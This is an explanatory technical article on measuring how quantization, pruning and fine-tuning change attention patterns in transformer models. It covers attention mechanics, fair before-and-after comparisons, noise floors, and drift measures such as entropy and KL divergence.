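# Measuring how quantization, pruning and fine-tuning change attention in transformers

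## How attention works and where compression and fine-tuning reach it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives a probability for every possible next token. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between token positions. People often alter a trained transformer before deploying it by storing its numbers in fewer bits, deleting parts of it, or training it further on their own material. They then run a benchmark, but a score close to the original doesn't show whether the model still works the same way inside.

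A compressed model can match the original's accuracy while giving different answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six ways of quantizing chat models on seven benchmarks. Up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original because the switches in the two directions nearly cancelled. When a model gets a question wrong, its top two options tend to have similar probabilities, so a small disturbance swaps them more easily, sometimes making the answer correct. Singh (2026), in the single-author preprint *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found the same cancellation in public item-by-item records for models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy was identical in 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, but in 128 of those 145 the two models got different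 items right.

If a model answers differently after compression or fine-tuning, something in its computation has changed, but the answer alone doesn't locate the change. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that evaluations of compression usually stop at end-task performance and pay little attention to where compression modifies a model's internals. Attention is a sensible place to start looking because it is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another. The reference model is the model before compression or fine-tuning, and the changed model is the same model afterwards. Attention drift is any measured difference between their attention on the same inputs.

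### One head, step by step

Many small units called attention heads compute attention in parallel. They read from the residual stream, a running vector that the network keeps at every token position. This vector starts as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers for that token), and each layer reads from it and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and through which all layers communicate.

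Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, after the rescaling (layer normalization) that modern models apply before a layer reads it. The head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The first three turn each $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W_K, \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

The query at position $i$ meets the key at position $j$ in a dot product, which gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

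$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $d_h$ is the head dimension, the length of a query or key. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, also introduced the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_h$, so the raw scores in a wide head would grow large and push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. In a model that predicts the next token, a position cannot attend to later ones, so the mask sets their scores to minus infinity and the softmax gives them zero weight. The formulas leave out position information, which many models add by rotating queries and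 keys.

The probabilities $a_{ij}$ for one position $i$ are that position's attention pattern. They sum to one.

Take the tokens "the", "cat", "sat" and a head of dimension 4, so that the divisor is 2. Suppose the query at "sat" is (1, 2, 0, 1) and the three keys are (2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The dot products are 4, 2 and 0, and the scores are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the query at "cat" is (1, 1, 1, 0), its scores for the two tokens it can see are 1.5 and 1, and the same steps fill in the second row:

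| Position | reads from "the" | from "cat" | from "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| "cat" | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 |
| "sat" | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

To keep the arithmetic short, each value vector here has only two numbers, (0.1, 0.1) for "the", (2, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "sat". The attention-weighted sum at "sat" is (0.556, 0.157). The output matrix $W_O$ maps that sum to a vector as wide as the residual stream, and the head adds the result to the stream at the position of "sat". "The" gets two thirds of the attention but supplies only 0.067 of the first component, while "cat" supplies 0.489 with a quarter of the attention. How much a token contributes to the head's output therefore depends on the size of its value vector as well as its attention weight.

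### Layers, neurons and the attention sink

A layer runs several heads in parallel on the same residual stream. The original transformer had eight per layer, each of dimension 64, in a stream 512 numbers wide. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the combination as one matrix applied to the heads' joined outputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so it makes sense to inspect heads one at a time. A feed-forward network, or MLP, follows the heads and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the entries after the nonlinear function neurons. An MLP has no attention pattern, but its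 output is added to the stream and so affects the input to every later head.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In plots of a language model's attention, it usually appears as a bright first column. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, attribute it to the softmax. Attention probabilities must sum to one, so a head must assign attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens are visible from every later position. When the researchers let the language model Llama-2-13B see only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. Perplexity was 5.40 when the model saw the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, and 5.60 when line breaks replaced those first four,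 so position mattered far more than meaning.

The sink token need not be a special start-of-text marker. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's keys and values are both unusually small, and that it scores highly because queries point in nearly the same direction as its key. High attention on a small value adds little to the residual stream, as with "the" in the worked example. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue that models learn this because it is useful. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of attention goes to the start token. They also examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to an apostrophe when one has just occurred. Otherwise it attends to the start token, whose value is the smallest, so the head adds little. When they removed the start token from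 Gemma's input, attention spread more evenly, and swapping "greatest" for "best" changed the other tokens' representations much more.

Whether the sink is only an off position remains an open question. According to a recent analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink also encodes structured, global information that affects the output. This is a second-hand report of one argument, but it is reason enough not to assume that every change at the first token is harmless.

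### The interventions

Post-training quantization stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits without retraining it. Four bits can represent only 16 levels, so the method sets a scale for each group of weights and rounds each weight to an available level. Some schemes also round activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs. The label W8A16, for example, means 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

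Pruning removes parts of a model, usually by setting them to zero. The removed part can be a single weight, a row or column of a matrix, a neuron, an attention head or an entire layer. Quantization, by contrast, keeps every parameter but at lower precision (*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, 2026). Dutta and colleagues pruned individual weights of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and, separately, dropped its last layers. In both cases, the number of answers that switched rose steadily while benchmark accuracy barely changed.

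Full fine-tuning continues training a network on new data. It can change every weight, in any layer or attention head.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the matrices. For a matrix $W$, it learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + BA$, with $BA$ scaled by a constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 correction to it needs 65,536. The practitioner's choice of which matrices to correct determines how LoRA can affect the attention patterns.

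### Direct and indirect routes to a changed pattern

A head's attention scores depend only on its input from the residual stream and its query and key matrices. An intervention can therefore change the attention pattern directly, by altering the head's query or key computation, or indirectly, by altering that input.

A little algebra separates the two. Write $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, so that the score before scaling is $x_i M x_j^\top$. Let the intervention change $M$ by $E$, and let changes earlier in the network move the residual stream at the two positions by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. The score then changes by

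$$\underbrace{x_i E x_j^\top}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{\delta_i M x_j^\top + x_i M \delta_j^\top + \delta_i M \delta_j^\top}_{\text{indirect}} \;+\; \text{terms containing both } E \text{ and a } \delta$$

In a quantized model, $E$ comes from rounding. With a LoRA adapter on the query or key matrix, $E$ has low rank. If pruning sets a head's query matrix to zero, $E$ equals $-M$ and all the head's scores are equal. Computing the changed head's pattern on the reference model's residual stream sets every $\delta$ to zero, which leaves only the direct part.

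Suppose an intervention changes the key of "cat" in the worked example so that its dot product with the query at "sat" rises from 2 to 3. The attention pattern then moves from (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) to (0.574, 0.348, 0.078). "The" and "sat" lose attention even though their keys are unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to one. Adding the same amount to every score in a row, however, does not change the pattern, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

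Suppose instead that the intervention changes the value matrix, and the value of "cat" drops from (2, 0) to (1, 0). The pattern stays at (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), but the head's weighted sum falls from (0.556, 0.157) to (0.311, 0.157), which changes the residual stream at "sat". A head in a later layer builds its queries and keys from that stream, so its pattern can shift even though its own matrices are unchanged. Elhage and colleagues call an earlier head's influence on a later head's queries Q-composition, and its influence on the keys K-composition. They worked these out on attention-only models of at most two layers, but the additive structure is common to transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that any component can influence any later component, even in non-adjacent layers, because each adds its output to one shared stream.

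For a standard layer, in which the MLP follows the heads, and with the same input tokens in both models, the possibilities are these:

| What changes | Patterns in that layer | Patterns in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key matrix | Can change directly | Can change indirectly |
| Value or output matrix | Stay the same | Can change indirectly |
| MLP weights | Stay the same | Can change indirectly |
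| Token embeddings | (before the first layer) | Can change indirectly, from the first layer on |

The learned scale in the layer normalization before the attention heads can be multiplied into the query and key matrices without changing the result, so it counts as part of them. In many current models, several heads share one key matrix, so altering that matrix affects the attention patterns of every head in the group.

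The table helps interpret reported drift in a particular head. If an adapter changes only value matrices, all drift is indirect and the first layer should show none. A difference there points to an error in the comparison, such as mismatched inputs. In a model quantized throughout, a head deep in the network is subject to both direct and indirect changes. Its drift alone is not enough to conclude that rounding damaged that head, since the cause may be many layers earlier.

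### Two meanings of "attention weights"

Papers use "attention weights" to mean either the probabilities $a_{ij}$, which the model computes afresh for every input, or the stored matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, which stay fixed when it runs. Ferrando and colleagues use the term for the probabilities and, in the same passage, call the projections "weight matrices". Here, "attention pattern" always means the probabilities, and the matrices are referred to by name.

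The confusion matters most in work on compression, where "pruning attention" or "quantizing attention" may refer to either the attention probabilities or the weights. In *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied the probabilities in BERT and RoBERTa, two older text-encoding models. They set nearly 80% of them to zero with a relative accuracy loss below 1% on question answering and sentiment analysis, and explicitly left weight quantization aside. By "attention values" they mean these probabilities, not the value vectors $v_j$. Their result does not show that 80% of a query matrix can be zeroed, because their method changes the probabilities after the softmax, whereas pruning a query matrix changes the scores that go into it.

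Low-precision arithmetic can also change attention patterns while leaving every stored matrix identical to the original. *Full-Stack FP4* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studies pretraining rather than compression of a finished model, uses separate recipes for the projections and the attention computation. Within attention, it runs the query-key product in 4 bits and keeps the product of probabilities and values in 16. Rounding the queries and keys for the first product can change a pattern directly, and comparing the two models' weight files would not reveal the change.

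## Setting up a fair before-and-after comparison

Two runs are comparable only when the intervention is the one thing that differs between them. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a fixed probe set, split it into tokens once, and save the token numbers.
2. Run the reference model and the changed model on exactly those tokens, with the same software, number format and batch size.
3. Record the attention pattern of every head at every position.
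4. Measure the difference between matching patterns and store it by layer, head and position.
5. Average only after that.
6. Compare the reference model with itself under slightly different running conditions, to see how much drift appears when nothing has changed.

### Which texts to use

The probe set needs no labels because the comparison doesn't involve scoring answers. In the single-author preprint *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using 200 unlabeled images for one task and 222 for another. Xia kept these images separate from the training images. Some quantization methods tune their rounding on a small sample of text, and the probe set should exclude that sample too.

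For a language model, the set of inputs should include text from the target task, general text and long inputs. Attention drift on the target task is hard to interpret by itself, because a fine-tuned model may need to attend differently there. Drift on general text is more likely to be a side effect. With long inputs, each head has more tokens to attend to and rounding errors can accumulate more, so a model that passes a check on 200-token paragraphs can still fail on 30,000-token contracts.

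The content of the text can also affect attention. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that Pythia-2.8B and GPT-2-XL, before any pruning, had more concentrated attention when processing memorised sequences than when processing others. A probe set of famous passages may therefore give a different result from one of private documents, so it is best to report each kind of text separately.

### Identical tokens, not each model's own output

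If both models generate their own answers to the same prompts, their attention is directly comparable only until the answers differ by a token. After that, the models are processing different texts, so position 200 in one run no longer corresponds to position 200 in the other.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers when the hardware or batch size changes. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always taking the most probable next token. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning, over 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" and the rest of the answer was different.

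To compare attention during generation, researchers can have the reference model generate the answers once, then run each model over the saved text in a single pass. Comparing token IDs rather than text strings can also reveal that a fine-tuned model comes with a changed tokenizer or chat template.

### Getting the patterns out

Most deployed models compute attention with a fused kernel, a GPU routine that combines the score, softmax and weighted-sum steps. It processes the keys in blocks, keeping running sums of the exponentials and the weighted values, which it rescales as new blocks arrive. It produces the head's output without ever holding a complete row of attention probabilities, so it can't return them. The alternative, which Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation calls "eager", builds the full matrix of probabilities in memory. Xia (2026) used eager attention for this reason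 in *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP*.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads reading 8,192 tokens produces about 69 billion attention probabilities, which take up 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. To avoid storing them all, one can compute the measures one layer at a time and discard each layer's matrices afterward, or keep only selected query positions. One can also leave the fused kernel in place, save its input queries and keys, and recompute the attention patterns separately at higher precision.

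Switching to the explicit version also changes the rounding. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) compared both versions with a 64-bit calculation and found that Flash Attention, a common fused kernel, deviated roughly ten times more than the explicit version when both used the 16-bit BF16 format. The gap grew with sequence length. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) reports that two mathematically equivalent kernels differed by only about one part in ten million per block and head, but over 32 layers this could affect whether a model found a single planted fact in a long text. The original and modified models should therefore use the same implementation, and its outputs should agree closely with those of the deployed version.

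Switching to a standard explicit attention implementation can remove the change being measured. If the changed model computes its query-key product in 4 bits, as in the FP4 work of Ding and colleagues, the explicit implementation will compute that product at ordinary precision, so the comparison will miss any drift caused directly by the 4-bit computation.

Masking can also go wrong when a custom attention function is used to record patterns. Hugging Face warns that its library skips mask creation if the user registers such a function without a matching mask function. Every token can then attend to later tokens and to padding, and the library raises no error. Masking also fails if the user passes a mask of ones and zeros to the explicit implementation. That implementation adds the mask to the scores, so a zero leaves a token visible and only minus infinity hides it. The rows still sum to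 one in both cases, but the user can detect the error by checking whether every entry for a later token is exactly zero.

### Padding, special tokens and position

Texts of different lengths need padding tokens to fit in one batch. The simplest way to avoid padding is to run texts one at a time or group them by length. If padding is used, researchers need to exclude every attention row that belongs to a padding token and check that real tokens give padding no attention.

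The start token must be the same in both runs, because removing it changes attention patterns throughout the network, as Barbero and colleagues found with Gemma. The attention sink can dominate an average, so it can be removed and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. Xia did something similar in the forgetting study, measuring attention from CLIP's summary token to the 49 image patches and excluding the token's attention to itself.

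Rescaling hides any movement of attention into or out of the removed token. In the earlier example, "sat" attends to "the", "cat" and "sat" in the proportions 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the score of "the" falls from 2 to 1, these become 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. About a quarter of the head's attention has moved away from "the", but the rescaled pattern over "cat" and "sat" is (0.731, 0.269) both before and after. The sink's share should therefore be stored as a separate number.

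A token's position limits how widely it can spread its attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so its pattern never changes, and including it pulls every average towards zero. The tenth token can spread its attention over ten tokens and the thousandth over a thousand. Comparing each position with the same position in the other model keeps these differences from distorting the results, provided the probe texts have the same lengths in both runs.

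### Why averaging comes last

Averaging attention patterns across heads before measuring drift can hide large changes. Suppose one head moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) and another does the opposite. Each has shifted most of its attention, but their average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so the measured drift is zero.

Averaging over layers can also hide a large change and where it occurred. Attention entropy measures how spread out an attention pattern is. In Xia's forgetting study, full fine-tuning on pet photographs at the highest learning rate lowered it by 18.5% in the last layer but left it within 1.8% of its original value in the first four layers.

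Matching heads by number works only if both models number them the same way. Pruning software that deletes heads instead of setting them to zero may renumber the rest, so that head 5 in the pruned model is head 6 in the original.

### The noise floor

Computers round after almost every operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, which keeps only 7 bits for the fraction. Swapping the last two numbers changes the final bit of the sum.

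The order in which a GPU adds numbers often depends on the batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a server groups a request with whatever other requests have arrived, and that GPU routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) states that even the first item of a batched matrix product may not be bitwise identical to the same product computed alone. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch size the largest source of such differences, as does a Thinking Machines post quoted by Willison (2025). Batch-invariant kernels remove this source by keeping the same order at every batch size.

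A useful test of the noise floor is to repeat the reference run with a change that should not matter, such as a different batch size or kernel, and apply the same drift measure. Repeating the run under identical conditions is a poor test because it may return exactly the same numbers and suggest a floor of zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study of token probabilities on several kinds of processor, used batch sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is a reasonable range here too.

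Running the same model in two different ways can change its output more than a mild intervention does. A model can process a text in one pass, or token by token while reusing stored keys and values, and the two methods are mathematically equivalent. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, compared the next-token probabilities from the two methods using KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence was about 0.00000000008 in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), 0.00002 in the 16-bit format FP16 and 0.001 in BF16. Rounding one layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 8 bits caused a divergence of 0.00004 to 0.00026. Someone who ran the original model one way and the quantized model the other way in BF16 could mistake the difference in procedure for damage from quantization.

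These studies measured generated tokens and output probabilities, so their figures do not carry over to attention patterns. The noise floor has to be measured separately for each head, on the model and probe set being studied. Drift in a head is evidence of change only if it exceeds that head's drift when the model is compared with itself. If the threshold is the 99th percentile of these self-comparisons, about ten of 1,024 heads will exceed it by chance even when nothing has changed.

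Using more probe texts won't necessarily average out the numerical error. According to *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025), rounding errors in BF16 can all push in the same direction when the numbers being added are mostly negative. Higher precision is a more reliable fix. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, FP32 reduced the share of diverging answers from over 90% to 2.2%. Storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in FP32 kept the share below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full FP32. Calculating in FP32 suits models with quantized weights, but not models with quantized activations, because their low-precision arithmetic is part of what is being tested. Whether the GPU is really using FP32 is also worth checking, because some Nvidia GPUs have a faster mode, TF32, that reads only the first 10 bits of each fraction. PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication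 but on for convolutions.

Besides numerical noise, the floor should account for how much the result might change with a different set of texts or, if the intervention involves chance, with another run of it. Fine-tuning, random pruning and quantization that depends on a sample of calibration text all involve chance. In the matched-learning-rate study, Xia measured attention entropy on five subsets of images, and it varied by about 0.06% of its value. In the forgetting study, Xia fine-tuned the same CLIP model on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with three random seeds. Entropy changed by 0.99% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. The training settings differed between the studies, but the comparison suggests that the seed mattered more than the choice of images.

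Uncertainty estimates also need to account for repeats that are not independent, such as runs of one configuration with different seeds. Xia had 48 runs but only 16 distinct configurations, and therefore calculated uncertainty by resampling the 16 configuration averages. Positions within a document are not independent either, so resampling whole documents gives a more realistic range than resampling positions.

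### What to hold equal between two methods

Comparing two interventions with each other, such as LoRA and full fine-tuning, also requires choosing which property to hold equal, because two methods never match in every respect. This choice can determine the result.

In Xia's EuroSAT runs, the difference between how full fine-tuning and LoRA changed attention entropy depended on the learning rates. When both methods used a rate of 0.0001, full fine-tuning lowered entropy by 2.34% and LoRA raised it by 0.98%. Xia then chose the best rate for each method on validation images, and the two rates differed by a factor of ten. At those rates, full fine-tuning raised entropy by 0.99% and LoRA by 0.98%, with test accuracies of 97.2% and 95.2%.

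Fine-tuning methods can reasonably be compared at equal learning rates or at equal target accuracy. Using equal learning rates isolates the effect of the method at one training setting, but one method may have barely learned the task. In the matched-learning-rate study, for example, LoRA reached only 19% accuracy on pet breeds at the lowest rate. In such a case, little drift doesn't show that the method is better. Someone choosing between two finished models will usually care more about the comparison at equal target accuracy.

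A third option is to match the size of the weight update relative to the original weights. For LoRA, this means multiplying the two low-rank matrices together and applying their scaling constant before measuring. The effect of an update also depends on which layers it changes. Xia found that training only the last layer at a high learning rate changed the weights more than a moderate full fine-tune did. Yet the model kept 83.8% of its original accuracy on an unrelated image task, compared with 22.3% after the full fine-tune.

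A pruning percentage can be a poor guide to how many parameters are removed. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) lists the share of parameters each setting removes. In GPT-2, pruning 10% of the attention heads zeroes 2.2% of the parameters, slightly less than the 2.3% zeroed by pruning 5% of the MLP groups. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 10% of the heads hold only 0.8% of the parameters.

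Comparisons of pruning methods also depend on how many heads each method removes from each layer. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), all twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 come from one checkpoint with no retraining, so differences between them can't come from the starting weights or retraining. But the magnitude method removes the heads with the smallest query weights across the whole model, while the random method removes a fixed share from every layer. A difference between their results could come from which heads each method picks or from how many it removes from each layer. A random control that removes the same number of heads from each layer as the magnitude method would separate these two explanations.

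Quantization schemes with the same nominal bit count can use different numbers of bits per weight. A "4-bit" scheme that also stores a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights uses 4.5 bits per weight, while one with a scale for every 128 uses 4.125. Activation precision also needs to match, since quantizing a model to 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations changes it differently from using 8 bits for both.

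### Inactive adapters and removed heads

A LoRA adapter often sits in a separate file, so it is easy to load the base model and forget to turn the adapter on. The run then measures the reference model twice, and attention falsely appears to be well preserved. Both of Xia's studies guard against this by scoring the images with the adapter active. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which splits attention output into contributions from each head, checked its code against the unmodified model with both zero and nonzero adapters. The same two tests work for attention drift. An adapter set to zero should reproduce the reference patterns up to the noise floor, and the trained adapter should change the model's outputs.

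After pruning, a head whose weights are all zero still produces an attention pattern, which can distort the average entropy across heads. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* divides by the number of active heads. This corrects the count but can leave a selection effect, since removing mostly low-entropy heads raises the average even if the surviving heads haven't changed. According to the paper, its pruning method does not use entropy to choose heads, but the method could still favour low-entropy heads indirectly. Comparing each surviving head with the same head in the reference model avoids this selection effect.

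### Calculating small KL divergences

KL divergence is a common measure of drift, and standard library functions can get it badly wrong when two patterns are close. For a reference pattern $p$ and a changed pattern $q$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The positive and negative terms nearly cancel. In the earlier example, where the score of "cat" rose by 0.5, the positive terms add up to 0.111 and the negative one is −0.086, which leaves 0.025. If the score rises by only 0.05, the positive terms add up to 0.0094 and the negative one is −0.0092, which leaves 0.0002. The terms are about ten times smaller but their sum is about a hundred times smaller, so rounding errors in the terms make up a much larger share of the sum.

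Yang and colleagues tested PyTorch's KL divergence functions on 8.5 million inputs with true divergences between 1 and $10^{-15}$. They established the true values with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed bounds. For the formulas that compare simple named distributions, 86% of FP32 results were off by at least 1% when the true value was near $10^{-7}$. In FP16, errors of that kind appeared near $10^{-3}$. At still smaller divergences, about 30% of the FP32 results were negative, which is impossible for a KL divergence. The test set deliberately contains many tiny divergences, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. When the true divergence was above 0.1, only 0.1% of FP32 values were off by 1% or more.

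The same paper also tested quantized versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 16,384 tokens, measuring next-token distributions rather than attention patterns. For two 8-bit versions, PyTorch's `F.kl_div` function in FP16 understated the average divergence by 19.0% and 4.4% and gave negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of tokens. With its default averaging, it returned exactly zero. When the researchers used the function to rank the 28 layers by sensitivity to quantization, 19 of the 378 pairs of layers were in the wrong order, although the most common setting still picked the right layers to protect.

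The cancellation should also affect attention patterns, since it comes from the distributions being close, but the error may be a different size. Setting negative results to zero doesn't help, because many wrong results are positive. Converting saved FP16 probabilities to 64 bits doesn't help either, because they have already been rounded.

The remedy that Yang and colleagues recommend is to start from the scores before the softmax. Applied to attention, with reference scores $s_j$ and changed scores $s'_j$, their formula becomes

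$$w_j = (s_j - s'_j) - \log \sum_m q_m e^{s_m - s'_m}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j q_j \left( w_j e^{w_j} - e^{w_j} + 1 \right)$$

Here $w_j = \log(p_j/q_j)$. No term in the second sum can be negative, so large terms of opposite sign no longer cancel. The sums should run only over tokens the position can attend to. The code should use 64-bit arithmetic with `expm1` and `log1p`, which stay accurate near zero. Two identical sets of scores should then give exactly zero.

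## Choosing a measure of attention change

An intervention can make a head spread its attention over more or fewer tokens, read from different tokens, or both. Concentration measures, such as entropy, reduce each attention pattern to one number, and the drift is the difference between the two models' numbers. Relocation measures, such as KL divergence, compare the two models' patterns token by token.

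At a position that can attend to five tokens, a head in the reference model might have attention weights of (0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). In one changed model, the first two weights are swapped, giving (0.20, 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05). In another, attention is more spread out but the first token still gets the most, with weights of (0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15).

| Measure | Reference | Swapped | Spread out |
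|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.158 | 1.158 | 1.505 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Effective support (tokens) | 3.18 | 3.18 | 4.50 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Fraction of tokens holding 95% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence from reference (nats) | 0 | 0.439 | 0.150 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Cosine similarity to reference | 1 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
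| Recall of the reference's top token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to the first token | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All five measures of concentration are the same for the swapped pattern as for the reference, although 40% of the head's attention has moved from one token to another.

### Measures of concentration

For an attention pattern $a$ over $n$ visible tokens, attention entropy is

$$H(a) = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \log a_j$$

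A token with zero attention adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is zero when one token gets all the attention, and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all tokens get equal shares. Entropy stays the same if the same probabilities are reassigned to different tokens, so a model with low entropy might be focusing on the wrong token. For this reason, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) pair entropy with Jensen-Shannon divergence in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, a study of quantized language models.

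Dividing entropy by its maximum, $\log n$, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, the entropy is 1.158 and $\log 5$ is 1.609, so the ratio is 0.72. The entropy and the maximum must use the same logarithm base. Zhou and colleagues use base 2 for the maximum, and dividing an entropy in nats by $\log_2 5$ would wrongly give 0.50. At the first position the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is another reason to leave that position out of averages.

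Effective support, $e^{H(a)}$, converts entropy into a number of tokens. If a head attends equally to $k$ tokens and to no others, its effective support is $k$. For uneven patterns the number is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to one token and spreads the rest evenly over 10,000 others. Its entropy is 1.246 nats and its effective support is 3.5 tokens, slightly more than in the five-token reference pattern, where the top token gets only 60%. The long tail contributes most of the entropy even though it receives only a tenth of the attention.

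Xia also computed two other measures of concentration in the forgetting study. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, requires sorting the probabilities from smallest to largest, $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(n)}$:

$$G(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} (2k - n - 1)\, a_{(k)}$$

It is 0 for equal shares and $(n-1)/n$ when one token gets everything. The other measure is the smallest fraction of tokens that together hold at least 95% of the attention. In the reference pattern, the top four tokens hold exactly 95%, so the fraction is 0.80. If the first token lost 0.002 to the last two in equal parts, all five tokens would be needed and the fraction would jump to 1. The fraction can therefore change abruptly after a tiny shift in attention, or stay fixed through a large one. It also depends heavily on the tail of faintly attended tokens. In the case with 10,000 faint tokens,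 reaching 95% takes 5,001 tokens, although effective support is only 3.5.

Both measures depend on how many tokens the position can attend to, including tokens that get no attention. Adding 95 such tokens to the example raises the Gini coefficient from 0.50 to 0.975 for the reference pattern and from 0.20 to 0.96 for the spread-out one. A difference that is clear in a short text therefore becomes small in a long one. Adding these tokens doesn't change entropy or effective support.

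Xia expresses the change in a measure $M$ as a percentage of the reference model's value:

$$\Delta M = 100 \times \frac{M_{\text{changed}} - M_{\text{reference}}}{M_{\text{reference}}}$$

At a single position, the percentage change in entropy is the same for raw and normalized entropy because $\log n$ cancels. It is unreliable when the reference entropy is close to zero. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plotted entropy for each head and found some heads that stay below about 0.00001 for every query. If the entropy of such a head rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001, it has grown by 900%, but almost no attention has moved. For these heads, it makes more sense to report the difference in nats.

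### Measures of relocation

KL divergence, whose formula is in the previous section, averages the log ratio $\log(p_j/q_j)$ over the tokens, weighting each by its reference probability $p_j$. In the swapped example, only the first two tokens contribute, giving $0.60 \log 3 - 0.20 \log 3$, or 0.439 nats. The divergence depends on the order of its arguments. For the spread-out pattern, it is 0.150 nats with the reference first and 0.185 nats with the reference second.

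Putting the reference first makes the measure most sensitive to tokens that the reference model attends to and the changed model has stopped attending to. If the attention on such a token falls to exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. Tokens that only the changed model attends to have a much weaker effect. Suppose the changed model gives 20% of its attention to a token that received none in the reference model, and the attention on every other token shrinks by a fifth. The divergence is then $\log 1.25$, or 0.223 nats, whereas the reverse divergence is infinite.

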